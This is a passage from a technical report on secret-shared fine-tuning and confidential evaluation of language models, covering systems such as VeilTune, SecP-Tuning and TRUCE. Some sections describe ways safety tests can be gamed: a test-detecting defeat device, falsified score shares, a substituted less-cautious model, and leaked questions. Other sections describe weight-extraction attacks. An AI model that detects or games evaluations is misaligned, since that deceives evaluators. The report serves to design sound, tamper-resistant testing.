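The owners also see each intermediate version of the detector. In plain averaging, the difference between two successive versions is the average update, so each owner learns the sum of the updates in every round. With three owners, each can subtract its own update to get the sum of the other two.

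Individual records are harder to recover from a sum of updates than from a single update. In the earlier example, if a second record has an input of 3 and an error signal of 0.3, the summed changes are 0.5 for *b* and 2.3 for *w*. Dividing the second sum by the first gives 4.6, a weighted average of 7 and 3 that matches neither input. Training on many records between rounds obscures individual records further, but unevenly, and an unusual record may still stand out.

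The first layer of a language model can leak more directly, because it has a separate row of weights for each token. In simple gradient descent, only the rows for tokens in the training text change. If the row for a rare token changes, at least one owner's conversations contained that token. Freezing this layer, as adapter training normally does, removes this leak. Hiding each owner's update also makes poisoned updates harder to spot.

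### Hiding the model as well

*PriFFT* addresses the exposure of the model by having the server and each data owner act as two computing parties, which hold shares of both the trainable weights and the owner's examples. They carry out the training steps together, so the owner does not see the trained weights and the server does not see the records. This is a form of training on shares, which goes well beyond adding up updates.

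You et al. tested it on small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, training only the last layers. On three tasks, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. In a setting where truncation used fewer resources, the drop was 1.4 to 3.6 points.

| BERT-large, one batch of 64 examples | Time on a GPU | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| *PriFFT*, careful truncation | 3.12 seconds | 622 megabytes |
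| *PriFFT*, cheaper truncation | 0.99 seconds | 87 megabytes |
| Same job with ABY2, an earlier MPC protocol | 10.51 seconds | 2.66 gigabytes |

One of the tasks, judging whether film reviews are positive, has about 67,000 training examples. At the more careful setting's rate, one pass through them would take just under an hour and generate about 650 gigabytes of traffic.

These figures favor *PriFFT* over ABY2, but they omit the time for ordinary training, which a developer would want for comparison. The test network had a delay of only 0.21 milliseconds, so companies in different cities would wait much longer. The paper's traffic formulas cover only the online phase, so they leave out the large keys that function secret sharing needs. For a detector built on a public model, secure aggregation would take far less work. The extra work makes sense only if the trained weights are also worth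 keeping secret from the data owners.

### Merging separate experts

*FlexOlmo* (2025), a project of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), keeps each owner's contribution separate instead of averaging them, and uses no secret sharing. Each owner trains an expert, a separate set of weights, on its own data alongside a frozen public model. The owners then merge the experts into one model, in which a router decides which experts process each token. They do not need to train at the same time or exchange updates every round, and they can remove an owner's expert if that owner leaves. Removing an owner's influence from an averaged model may mean training again, because it is mixed into the same weights as everyone else's.

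For the misuse detector, separate experts could also avoid the weakness of majority voting, because the router could send a new kind of fraud to the expert from the one developer that has seen it. This works only if the router can match the new fraud to that expert, which is difficult when nobody can train the router on the combined records.

The drawback is that everyone who holds the merged model also holds each company's expert separately. A rival can prompt one company's expert directly, and if it outputs a passage from a private conversation, the rival knows which company's user wrote it. With secure aggregation, members never see a set of weights produced by only one company's data.

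## Training a model on shares

Secure aggregation hides each owner's update, but every owner still receives the current model in every round. If the developers want nobody to hold the weights until training ends, they can secret-share the records and train entirely on shares. The computing parties then repeat the training step a hundred times or more without seeing a record, a prediction or a weight.

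### From image classifiers to language models

The early systems trained small models, mostly for images. SecureML (2017) trained linear models and simple neural networks. FALCON (2020) used three parties, could withstand a malicious one, and could train AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights. CrypTen (2021) supported graphics processors and had an interface close to that of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Piranha (2022) was built specifically for graphics processors.

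These systems usually started training from random weights. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model is harder, according to Xie and colleagues, because some of its activations are too large for fixed-point arithmetic and some of its optimiser's stored values are too small. Their system, *VeilTune*, trains an adapter by running the whole training step on shares, and they believe it is the first to do this for a language model.

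### One training step

*VeilTune* uses two semi-honest computing parties and a dealer that colludes with neither. One party, the data owner, has labelled examples. The other, the model owner, has an adapter, which it may already have trained on its own data. The base model is RoBERTa-large, whose weights are public. The adapter changes two attention matrices in each of the last eight of the model's 24 blocks. With LoRA matrices of width 4, the adapter has 131,072 weights, compared with about 355 million in the base model.

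Xie and colleagues used 16 training examples per class and batches of 32, so in a two-class task every batch contains the whole training set. They treated classification as filling in a blank. For the misuse detector, the parties could add "This request is ___" to the end of a conversation and compare the model's scores for "harmful" and "harmless".

The first 16 blocks contain no adapter weights and the base weights are public, so the data owner runs these blocks alone at ordinary speed. It then secret-shares the labels and the output of the sixteenth block, and the model owner secret-shares the adapter. The parties do the rest of the computation on shares.

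In the forward pass, the parties run the last eight blocks and get a score for each of the two words, which softmax turns into proportions. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, but the parties need only its gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each score rose slightly. For each score, the gradient is the predicted proportion minus the correct one. If the model gives "harmful" 0.7 and "harmless" 0.3, and the conversation was harmless, the gradients are 0.7 and −0.7. Each party does this subtraction on its own shares, without exchanging messages.

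In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the parties carry these error signals back through the blocks to find the gradient for every adapter weight. Suppose the adapter had only two weights, A = 3 and B = 0.5, and added *h* × A × B to a layer's output, with *h* = 2. If the error signal for that output is 0.1, the gradient for B is 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 and the gradient for A is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. All these numbers are secret, so the parties multiply them with Beaver triples.

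The step ends with the optimiser, Adam, updating the weights. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and moves the weight in proportion to the result. On shares, this requires an inverse square root for every adapter weight. The parties find the rough size of each number with the same 41 comparisons as in layer normalisation. At 432 bytes each, the comparisons for all the adapter weights total about 2.3 gigabytes per step.

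The table shows what one training step required over a simulated local network. The model was trained on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| Part of the step | Time | Traffic per party |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products in the forward pass | 4.9 seconds | 0.7 GB |
| Softmax | 8.4 seconds | 3.1 GB |
| GELU | 26.5 seconds | 15.3 GB |
| Layer normalisation | 3.8 seconds | 0.6 GB |
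| Backward pass | 9.5 seconds | 2.9 GB |
| Adam update and error check | 6.3 seconds | 3.3 GB |
| Whole step | 59.6 seconds | 25.9 GB |

The backward pass generates about a seventh as much traffic as the forward pass, because the parties saved the derivatives it needs during the forward pass and can multiply by the public weights without exchanging messages. The dealer's random numbers add another 6.8 gigabytes per step, which the parties can receive before training starts.

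### Less padding and safer arithmetic

Part of the saving comes from skipping work that cannot affect the result. Packing the real tokens together instead of padding every example to the same length cut the traffic of a step, excluding the update, from 42.0 to 22.6 gigabytes. In the last block, only the output at the blank affects the prediction, so the parties skip most of the calculation for the other tokens. Without this shortcut, the 22.6 gigabytes would have been 25.5.

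Training also produces a wider range of numbers than prediction does. CrypTen's standard inverse square root is accurate only for inputs between about 0.1 and 100. In RoBERTa, layer normalisation applies it to numbers above 100, and nearly all of Adam's averages of squared gradients are below 0.1. Adam stores the resulting errors, so they distort every later training step, whereas a bad approximation during prediction spoils only one answer.

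Xie and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each number by a power of two until it lies between 0.5 and 1. For example, 12 is 0.75 × 2⁴. The inverse square root of 0.75 is about 1.155, and dividing that by 2² gives 0.289, the inverse square root of 12. The approximation only has to work on this narrow range, so it is accurate for any input. The parties also keep the power of two secret. The gradient was within 0.54% of the exact value with *VeilTune*'s versions of the nonlinear functions, while the error with CrypTen's was about 800 million times as large as the gradient itself.

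The parties need a different remedy for very small numbers. With 16 fractional bits, the smallest positive number they can store is about 0.000015. On SST-2, 91% of Adam's averages of squared gradients were smaller than that. Suppose a weight has an average gradient of 0.001 and an average squared gradient of 0.000001. Adam should divide 0.001 by the square root of 0.000001, which is also 0.001, and get 1. But the parties would store the squared gradient as 0, and the step could become enormous. They therefore multiply all gradients by 8,192 before the update. The two averages become 8.192 and about 67.1, and 8.192 divided by the square root of 67.1 is still 1. Scaling the error signals in the backward pass in a similar way reduced the gradient's error from 15.7% to about 0.5%.

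### Discarding a corrupted step

Local truncation occasionally makes a product wrong by more than four billion, and a training step truncates millions of values. Xie and colleagues accept these failures and throw away the steps they spoil. A corrupted gradient typically has entries of around 10 million, while a sound one has entries of about 1 or less. The parties compare every entry with 10 and combine the results into one secret bit, which is 1 if every entry passes and 0 if any fails. They then calculate

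new weight = old weight + bit × (proposed weight − old weight).

If the old weight is 0.50 and the proposed weight is 0.48, the result is 0.48 when the bit is 1 and 0.50 when it is 0. The parties treat Adam's stored averages in the same way, so a corrupted step changes neither the weights nor the averages. They keep the bit secret because failures are more likely when the secret numbers are large, so knowing which steps failed would reveal something about the data.

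The exact threshold hardly matters, because the largest gradient entry was never between 10,000 and a million in any of the 1,650 steps across 12 training runs. It was below 1 in 1,037 steps and above a million in 532.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Steps discarded | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 17 | About 10% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
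| AG News (topics of news stories) | 56 | About 40% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 68 | About 40% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 100 | About 50% | 92.0% | 90.3% |

Training on shares gave accuracy 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than ordinary training. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the discarded steps, but when they left the same steps out of ordinary training, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on every task. Most of the 1.7-point loss on Yelp must therefore have another cause, perhaps rounding and approximation errors.

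In one RTE run, 38 of the 100 steps were corrupted. Accuracy was 65.7% when the parties discarded those steps and 52.7%, little better than guessing, when they kept them.

Losing steps could become a serious problem with longer texts, because the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure per token. A batch of 32 SST-2 sentences has about 540 tokens and avoids failure 90% of the time, while a Yelp batch has about 3,200 and avoids it half the time. At that rate, a batch of 32 conversations with 500 tokens each would avoid failure only about 3% of the time. Developers with long conversations would need much smaller batches or exact truncation, which takes more communication.

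### Training without a backward pass

In *SecP-Tuning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the backward pass. They report that it caused 691 of the 971 gigabytes of traffic in each step when they fine-tuned every weight of RoBERTa-large on shares, with inputs of 512 tokens. The weights were secret, so the parties could not multiply by them locally, as the parties in *VeilTune* do.

Their method does not change the model's weights. It trains a prompt, a set of 50 vectors that the data owner puts in front of each text. The data owner secret-shares the prompt and the text between two servers, which also hold shares of the secret model. The servers run the forward pass and return their shares of the output. The data owner combines them and calculates the loss on its own computer. It tests 20 candidate prompts at a time, then searches near the ones that had the lowest loss. The servers never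 have to calculate a gradient or an update.

Luo and colleagues also replace softmax in the attention layers with an approximation based on cosines. To find the cosine of a secret *x*, the servers open *x* + *t*, where *t* is a random number from the dealer, and use the identity

cos *x* = cos(*x* + *t*) cos *t* + sin(*x* + *t*) sin *t*.

The dealer has already given them shares of cos *t* and sin *t*, so this takes a single round. The approximation cut the traffic of a forward pass on 512 tokens from 205 to 57 gigabytes, but accuracy on Yelp fell from 91.5% to 85.2%.

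Trial and error also needs many more attempts, because each one yields only a loss, while a backward pass shows which way to move every weight. Xie and colleagues tested this with another forward-only method, which estimates each update from the losses of two forward passes. It took 929 steps to come within a point of its final accuracy, while Adam took 58, and it needed about 24 times as much traffic as Adam. Once the base weights are public and only an adapter needs training, avoiding the backward pass seems to increase total traffic.

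| Complete training run on SST-2 | What stays secret from the data owner | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeilTune* | The adapter | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB per party |
| *SecP-Tuning* | The base model | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB |
| Full fine-tuning on shares | All weights | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB |

Luo and colleagues measured the last two rows on their own hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. Hardware does not affect the traffic, but differences between the jobs do. Both of the larger runs kept the base model secret and used inputs of 47 tokens, while *VeilTune*'s inputs averaged 17. The 3.9-terabyte figure also excludes about one terabyte of random numbers from the dealer.

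*VeilTune* averaged 82.2% accuracy over the four tasks and *SecP-Tuning* averaged 76.9%, although *SecP-Tuning* did better on SST-2. Most of *VeilTune*'s advantage probably comes from training an adapter instead of a prompt. When Xie and colleagues trained the same adapter by trial and error without shares, it scored 81.7%, only 1.5 points less than with Adam.

All of these times are for a connection of 3 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.8 milliseconds. At 200 megabits per second and 40 milliseconds, which is more like a link between cities, *VeilTune* needed 27.7 hours for SST-2 and more than five days for Yelp.

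### What opened values give away

Training is much faster if the parties open some intermediate results along the way, and several systems do so. But each opened result can help reveal the secret weights, because it gives an equation involving them. Suppose a model's score is *wx* + *b*. A data owner that sees a score of 5 for its record *x* = 1 and 8 for *x* = 2 can work out that *w* is 3 and *b* is 2.

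Xie and colleagues showed that this attack works on real adapters. They acted as a data owner that follows the protocol and sees the model's hidden representations, the vectors it calculates for each token, for one batch of 32 examples. They then trained their own adapter until it produced the same vectors. On SST-2, the copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs, compared with 90.6% for a model that the data owner trained alone on its own examples. On the harder RTE task, the figures were 93.0% and 72.4%.

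One batch is enough because it contains more numbers than there are adapter weights to find. An SST-2 batch has about 540 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, or more than 550,000 numbers for 131,072 weights. The scores for the two label words provide only 64 numbers per batch and gave the data owner little or no advantage over training alone. But when the data owner added 512 public sentences to each batch, agreement on SST-2 rose to between 94% and 98%. Even a semi-honest data owner can add these sentences, because the protocol lets it choose its own inputs.

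The attack covered three systems, including *SecP-Tuning*, but Xie and colleagues changed that system so that the model owner had an adapter to protect. The published version gives the finished prompt to the data owner anyway, so the attack is not a fair criticism of it. Similarly, three developers who will all receive the finished detector do not need to worry much about one of them copying it early.

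Opening the hidden representations of a conversation could expose one developer's records to the others. A rival could guess the text, run each guess through the same public blocks, and check whether the vectors matched.

*FALCON* has a smaller leak when it divides by a secret number, because it reveals the powers of two on either side of that number. If the number is 12, the parties learn that it lies between 8 and 16. The same leak occurs in batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their spread across a batch, so the parties learn the rough spread of every batch. This is unlikely to expose a record, but an honest outside laboratory would not have disclosed it.

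### Training only the last layer

The owners can avoid most of the work if a public model already produces useful features. Each owner runs the public model on its own records, and the computing parties train only a new final layer. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase* (Ma, 2025) applies this method to 20,895 photographs of clothes. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and two computing parties trained a layer with about 24,000 weights to sort the photographs into 46 categories.

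Training on shares gave the same accuracy as ordinary training, 61.2%. It took 3.4 hours and 64 gigabytes of traffic, while ordinary training took 1.2 seconds. That is about 10,000 times slower, but each of the two machines had only one processor and one gigabyte of memory. Training on shares with squared error, a simpler loss that avoids exponentials and logarithms, took 1.4 hours and 14 gigabytes of traffic, but accuracy fell to 57.0%.

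Training took 1.2 hours with the original loss when one party held the labels in ordinary form. *PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) recommends a "semi-private" mode that decrypts the true and predicted labels during training, which is about three times as fast as keeping everything secret. That may suit the paper's setting, where a single company wants to train on customer data without its engineers seeing them. It is riskier between rivals, because a single layer's raw outputs are simple equations in the weights, of the form *wx* + *b*.

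Training only the final layer cannot make up for features that miss an important distinction, such as that between a security researcher's question and an attacker's. It is still a sensible first project for a pool, because the developers can find out whether combining their data helps before they pay for adapter training.

### Several data owners

In *VeilTune*, the only data owner is also a computing party. Three developers could keep the same training step but separate these roles. Each would run the public blocks on its own conversations and send shares of the results to two computing parties, which would treat all the shares as one training set. For 60,000 conversations of 128 tokens each, each computing party would receive about 63 gigabytes. The owners would send these shares only once, because the public blocks never change. Traffic per training step depends on batch size, so it would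 be the same with three owners as with one.

If two of the developers are the computing parties, the third has to trust them not to collude. Using more parties would require new versions of *VeilTune*'s protocols. Zhou notes that most earlier training systems were also built for a fixed number of parties, usually two to four.

*PriFFT* takes a different approach, in which each owner trains on shares with a central server. With secure aggregation, the server learns only the average gradient. Unlike the owners, however, it sees the trained weights in every round, so it can compare successive versions of the model to learn what the owners' data changed. This arrangement suits a developer that wants to improve its own model with other companies' records, provided those companies accept that the developer sees the averages.

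### A secret base model

If the base model is unreleased, the data owner cannot run the first 16 blocks alone, and the parties must run all 24 on shares. On SST-2, softmax, GELU and layer normalisation need about 19 gigabytes of messages per step for eight blocks, so they would need roughly 57 for 24. The matrix products would need messages too. The parties can mask each frozen weight matrix once and reuse the masked version throughout training, because opening the same number again reveals nothing new. They still need a fresh mask for each input they multiply it by. The backward pass can still stop at the seventeenth block, since the blocks below it have no adapter.

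Protecting the base model adds a lot of overhead. A misuse detector does not need an unreleased frontier model, so the developers would do better to agree on a public one.

### Choosing settings without seeing the data

Someone must choose training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step. Xie and colleagues chose theirs by running ordinary training with two learning rates and comparing the results on a separate development set. A pool cannot do this with its combined data. Each owner can test settings on its own records, but the best learning rate for one company's data may not be the best for the combined data of all three.

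The owners could use these tests to narrow the choice to two or three candidates. The computing parties would then train with each candidate on shares, compare the validation scores in secret and reveal only which candidate scored best. Each candidate requires a full training run, so a search over 20 settings, which is routine in ordinary training, would be feasible only for the smallest models.

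The setting chosen by tuning can itself reveal something about the data. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) gives an artificial example with a simple classifier. If the data contain outliers, accuracy peaks at an intermediate value of one setting. Without outliers, raising the setting only lowers accuracy. Anyone who sees the chosen value can therefore guess whether there were outliers. The paper presents this as a corner case, and choosing between two learning rates reveals at most one bit. The owners should still fix the list of candidate settings before they submit their data.

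Developers should also fix the number of training steps in advance. They normally stop when the validation score stops improving, but here each check would reveal something about the data to the parties. Xie and colleagues trained for 150 steps, or 100 for RTE.

### Finding bugs

Debugging is harder when the programmer cannot print the numbers. Ma first tried MP-SPDZ, a framework that supports many MPC protocols, but had trouble getting the compiled programs to read their input. The framework translates Python code into instructions for its own virtual machine, which made the errors hard to trace. Ma then switched to CrypTen, but it did not support the Adam optimiser, so Ma had to find new settings for a simpler one.

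The best defence against truncation failures is to run the same program on invented records, once on shares and once in ordinary arithmetic, and compare the gradients. The 0.54% error reported in *VeilTune* is a useful standard. If the difference is much larger, the programmers can compare the two runs layer by layer to find the operation that causes it. The invented records need to be as long as the real ones and produce equally large activations, or the test will miss the truncation failures.

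Some problems will appear only with the real data. Because nobody sees which steps *VeilTune* discards, a run in which every step failed would finish normally and return the adapter unchanged. The owners could agree to open the total number of discarded steps and the average loss over the whole validation set every 50 steps or so. The parties already hold shares of the bits that record whether each step was discarded, so they can add them up without exchanging messages. Both figures depend on the secret records, so they belong in the list of agreed outputs. However, an average over thousands of conversations reveals far less than the scores for a single batch.

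Each party should also save its shares of the adapter and of Adam's averages at regular intervals. If a machine fails 20 hours into a run, the parties can then continue from the last saved step without revealing any of the shared values.

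## Running a confidential evaluation on shares

Testing a finished model on shares takes less work than training one, because the computing parties run only the forward pass. The secrecy requirements also differ. The three developers all expected to receive the detector, but a confidential evaluation should not reveal the developer's weights to the evaluator or the evaluator's questions to the developer.

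### Why both sides want secrecy

Some developers offer to keep no record of the questions evaluators send through their interfaces, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may have no way to verify this. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because external tests are voluntary. If the developer instead gives the evaluator the weights, the questions stay private, but the developer has handed over an asset that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train.

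Leaked questions can make a score meaningless. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces and none out of ten recent problems. The model had probably memorised the answers to the older ones.

Knowing how a test works can be enough to cheat, even without the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and cut back their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is happening.

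One objection to secret tests is that outsiders cannot judge them. Another is that secrecy makes it harder for developers to help evaluators. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could have helped an outside team find more worrying behaviour in one of its models if it had known more about the team's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could check the evaluators, and that developers could help by giving evaluators more access and information.

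Truong and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark's design (what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so) and hiding its content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules). Similarly, the owner of the SAT, the American college admissions test, keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Publishing the design matters for private tests such as Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards, because Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers and its tests could favour those customers without outsiders being able to tell.

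MPC suits this division, except that the computing parties must know the program they run and so see the form of the scoring rule. The evaluator can still hide the numbers in it, such as the pass mark or the weight of each question, by secret-sharing them.

### From shared weights to a score

Suppose the developer is computing party A, the evaluator is party B, and a dealer that colludes with neither supplies the random numbers. The developer and evaluator first agree on the model's architecture, the number of questions, the maximum length and the scoring rule. The developer also has to disclose its tokeniser so that the evaluator can turn the questions into token numbers.

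The developer then secret-shares the weights. It can send the evaluator a short random seed, which the evaluator uses to generate its share of every weight. The developer's own share of each weight is the weight minus the evaluator's share. For a model with 7 billion weights, each party's shares take up 56 gigabytes at 8 bytes per weight. The evaluator secret-shares its questions and answer key in the same way.

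The token vectors are part of the secret weights here, so the parties have to look them up on shares. The evaluator represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the table of vectors gives that token's vector.

The parties run the forward pass and get shares of the model's score for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, they need only the scores for the letters A to D. They find the largest with three comparisons and record the choice as a secret list, such as (0, 1, 0, 0) for B. They then multiply this list entry by entry with the answer key, written in the same form, and add the results, which gives 1 if the model chose correctly and 0 otherwise. The four multiplications take a single round.

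Let *z*ᵢ be this secret bit for question *i*, and let *t* be the number of questions. Then

accuracy = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₜ) / *t*.

The number of questions is public, so the parties have to open only the sum. With five questions and a modulus of 1,000, it might look like this:

| Question | Right? | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 318 | 683 |
| 2 | 0 | 742 | 258 |
| 3 | 1 | 95 | 906 |
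| 4 | 1 | 560 | 441 |
| 5 | 0 | 871 | 129 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 3 | 586 | 417 |

The parties publish 586 and 417, which add up to 1,003, or 3 modulo 1,000. The model therefore got three answers right, an accuracy of 60%, and neither party knows which three.

The developer could cheat by publishing 587, which would raise the score to 80%. Because it has an obvious motive to do so, a protocol that assumes semi-honest parties is a poor choice when the developer is one of them. Authentication tags would catch the change, but few systems for language models include such protection. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that 55 assumed semi-honest parties and only four handled malicious ones. For now, the practical choice is to have two outside organisations do the computing.

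Computing on shares can also give a more precise score than counting right answers. Evaluators like to see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, because these reduce random variation in the score. Developers are reluctant to reveal them because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's architecture. The parties can instead select the probability of each correct answer in secret and open only the average. If the five probabilities are 0.7, 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, everyone learns that the average is 0.5 but not the probability for any single question.

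The parties should also agree on how many versions the developer may test and who receives each score. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of a model and published only the best result. A developer could do the same with a secret test. Repeated scores can also leak information about individual questions.

### What TRUCE measured

Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research made an early measurement of this kind of evaluation with TRUCE, their platform for secret benchmarks. They ran Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They did this once on an ordinary machine that both sides would have to trust, once in an enclave, and once under MPC between two machines. The total times below are the time per sample multiplied by the number of samples.

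| 5,153 samples | Time per sample | Total time | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| MPC | 12.27 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

MPC was about 230 times slower than ordinary computing, while the enclave was about 1% slower. Each MPC machine had an H100 graphics processor, and a 24-gigabit-per-second link connected the machines. The 12.27-second figure includes message exchange and is an average over ten samples of 100 tokens each, while the traffic figure covers the whole test set.

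That traffic comes to 38.6 gigabytes per sample. Sending it all in one direction would take 12.9 seconds, longer than the whole measurement, so the figure is presumably the total for both directions. Even in that case, the link must have been busy for about half the time, so a faster graphics processor alone would help less than one might expect.

The figures apparently leave out the delivery of cryptographic keys. TRUCE's MPC option uses SIGMA, a system based on function secret sharing, so it needs fresh keys for every input. According to Das and colleagues, SIGMA needs 255 gigabytes of keys per query for a model of this size, which cannot fit into 38.6 gigabytes of traffic. Sending the keys over the same link would take 85 seconds per sample, seven times as long as the computation. The keys for all 5,153 samples would total about 1.3 million gigabytes and take five days to send.

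The parties could receive the keys before the test, but they would then have to store them. They could also work in batches, deleting each batch of keys after use. In either case, the 17.6 hours cover only the online phase.

### Larger models since TRUCE

Progress since 2024 has mostly made private inference faster rather than extending it to larger models. Das and colleagues found that the largest dense model anyone had run with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. SIGMA reached that size in 2024, and no system had passed it by July 2026. One system has handled a 70-billion-parameter model, but it encrypts only part of the model's computation.

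*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports the best recent result with detailed figures for a model of more than a billion parameters. It replaces SIGMA's separate protocols for each nonlinear function with a common design that uses one packed set of comparisons and one table lookup. On GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, this reduced the online time for 128 tokens from 6.3 to 5.1 seconds and the size of the keys from 82 to 66 gigabytes. The paper assumes public weights unless stated otherwise, so a test of secret weights might take longer.

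| System | Model size | Computing parties | Time | Traffic | What the figures omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 7 billion | Two, plus a dealer | 23 seconds per pass | 12 GB | 255 GB of keys |
| *FuseFSS* | 1.3 billion | Two, plus a dealer | 5.1 seconds per pass | 3.9 GB | 66 GB of keys |
| PUMA | 7 billion | Three | 164 seconds per token | 2.1 GB | Processing the prompt |
| BumbleBee | 7 billion | Two | 832 seconds per token | 5.6 GB | No separate dealer |

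*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA takes about five minutes per token. The 164-second figure is for the second token, after the parties have processed the prompt.

The table does not rank the systems, because they differ in hardware, trust assumptions and accounting. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems they studied and found only one pair with directly comparable published results.

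Many of these systems also change the model to make it easier to run. Das and colleagues classed 40 as using approximations and 14 as modifying the architecture, while only seven ran the model exactly. These changes may not matter to a customer, but an evaluator needs to know how the real model behaves, and a small change could alter how often it refuses a dangerous request. Zhang and colleagues roughly halve the time by secretly choosing a model of suitable size for each input, which would defeat the purpose of testing one particular model. Before a real test, the evaluator should run an open model of similar design with and without the changes and count how often the answers differ.

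Evaluators should also be wary of faster schemes that reveal intermediate values in shuffled order. Das and colleagues cite attacks published in 2026 that recovered a model's weights despite the shuffling.

### Long answers, graders and agents

A multiple-choice question takes one pass through the model, but a written answer takes one per token. At PUMA's 164 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take almost 23 hours and generate about a terabyte of traffic. The parties would also have to choose each token in secret from tens of thousands of possibilities, rather than from the four in a multiple-choice question.

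The length of an answer can reveal its content. If the model stops after 20 tokens on a question about explosives, it has probably refused. The parties can hide this by always generating the maximum length and discarding everything after the answer ends. This takes five times the work if answers average 100 tokens and the maximum is 500.

Someone then has to grade the answers. Evaluators often use another language model for this, and the parties could run it on shares too. A grader with public weights would be easier to run, but it would need to use the same tokeniser as the tested model, since converting text between tokenisers on shares would be awkward.

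A simpler solution is to reveal the answers only to the evaluator. Ordinary customers already see a model's answers, so the developer gives up little. The evaluator can grade the answers with any model or have people read them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind enclave pilot in which staff of the outside evaluator, AVERI, graded the answers. The developer might object if the tested version had no safeguards, because its answers could be dangerous. The developer would also have to trust the evaluator's grading, or have a third party repeat it on a sample.

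Opening some outputs makes agent tests possible in principle. Suppose a model must break into a simulated computer network. The parties generate a command on shares and open it to the evaluator, who runs it in a test environment and secret-shares the result for the next step, so the simulated network doesn't have to run on shares. But a task with 50 commands of 200 tokens each requires generating 10,000 tokens, which would take 19 days at PUMA's speed, not counting the time to process the results. If the agent uses the developer's own search engine, the developer will see the search terms and may guess the question.

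### Hiding the architecture

MPC hides the numbers in a calculation, but the parties know which calculation they are doing. Most systems therefore reveal the number of layers in the model, their sizes and the type of each operation. Developers often want to keep these secret, because a rival that learns of a better architecture can get the same performance with less compute.

Dummy layers could disguise how many layers a model has. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a layer whose output weights are all zero changes nothing. If a model with 32 layers ran as one with 48, the parties would do 50% more work and would not know how many layers were real. Dummy layers cannot hide a new kind of layer, because the parties have to run its operations.

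Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. The choice of experts depends on the text, so revealing it could leak information about the question. Running every expert for every token would hide the choice but lose the saving in computation. The largest such model in Das and colleagues' review has 16.4 billion parameters and uses about 2.8 billion per token, so running every expert would use nearly six times as many weights.

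If outside organisations do the computing, the developer can disclose the architecture to them under contract and keep it from the evaluator. An enclave can hide the architecture from both the evaluator and the machine's operator.

### Which model did they test?

The protocol would correctly score the model a developer submitted for a safety test, but the developer could sell a less cautious one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every model version an identifier that doesn't reveal how it was built. This helps people compare tests of the same version, but a dishonest developer could attach the identifier to different weights.

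A commitment to the weights makes the identifier harder to misuse. The developer publishes the commitment before the test, and the parties check that the shared weights match it, as they can with training data. If a regulator later inspects the deployed weights, it can check them against the commitment. Without that inspection, the commitment proves only which weights the developer used in the test.

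The evaluator can check for a substituted model by mixing ordinary questions into the secret test. The developer cannot tell which questions these are, because it sees only shares. After the test, the evaluator sends the same questions to the public service from an ordinary customer account and compares the answers. If the two models disagree on 10% of such questions, the chance that they agree on all questions in a sample of 50 is about 0.5%. For Llama2-7B, 50 more questions would add about ten minutes to the online phase.

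This check requires revealing the answers to these questions to the evaluator. Some disagreement is normal, since fixed-point arithmetic can change the output when two options score almost equally, and many services generate text partly at random. The evaluator should use questions with short, definite answers and first measure how often an open model's answers differ between runs. It should also repeat the check periodically in case the developer changes the model.

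The public service could go further by attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that it came from the committed weights without revealing them. The proof would have to cover every operation in the model, so proving every answer from a large model would take a great deal of computation. The service could instead prove a random sample of its answers, provided it had to commit to each answer before learning whether that answer was in the sample. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would verify which model an evaluation runs on while hiding both the model and the test.

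The tested system can differ from the product even if their weights match, because the product may have a hidden system prompt, input and output filters, or a different way of choosing tokens. If the test is meant to measure the whole product, the commitment should cover these too.

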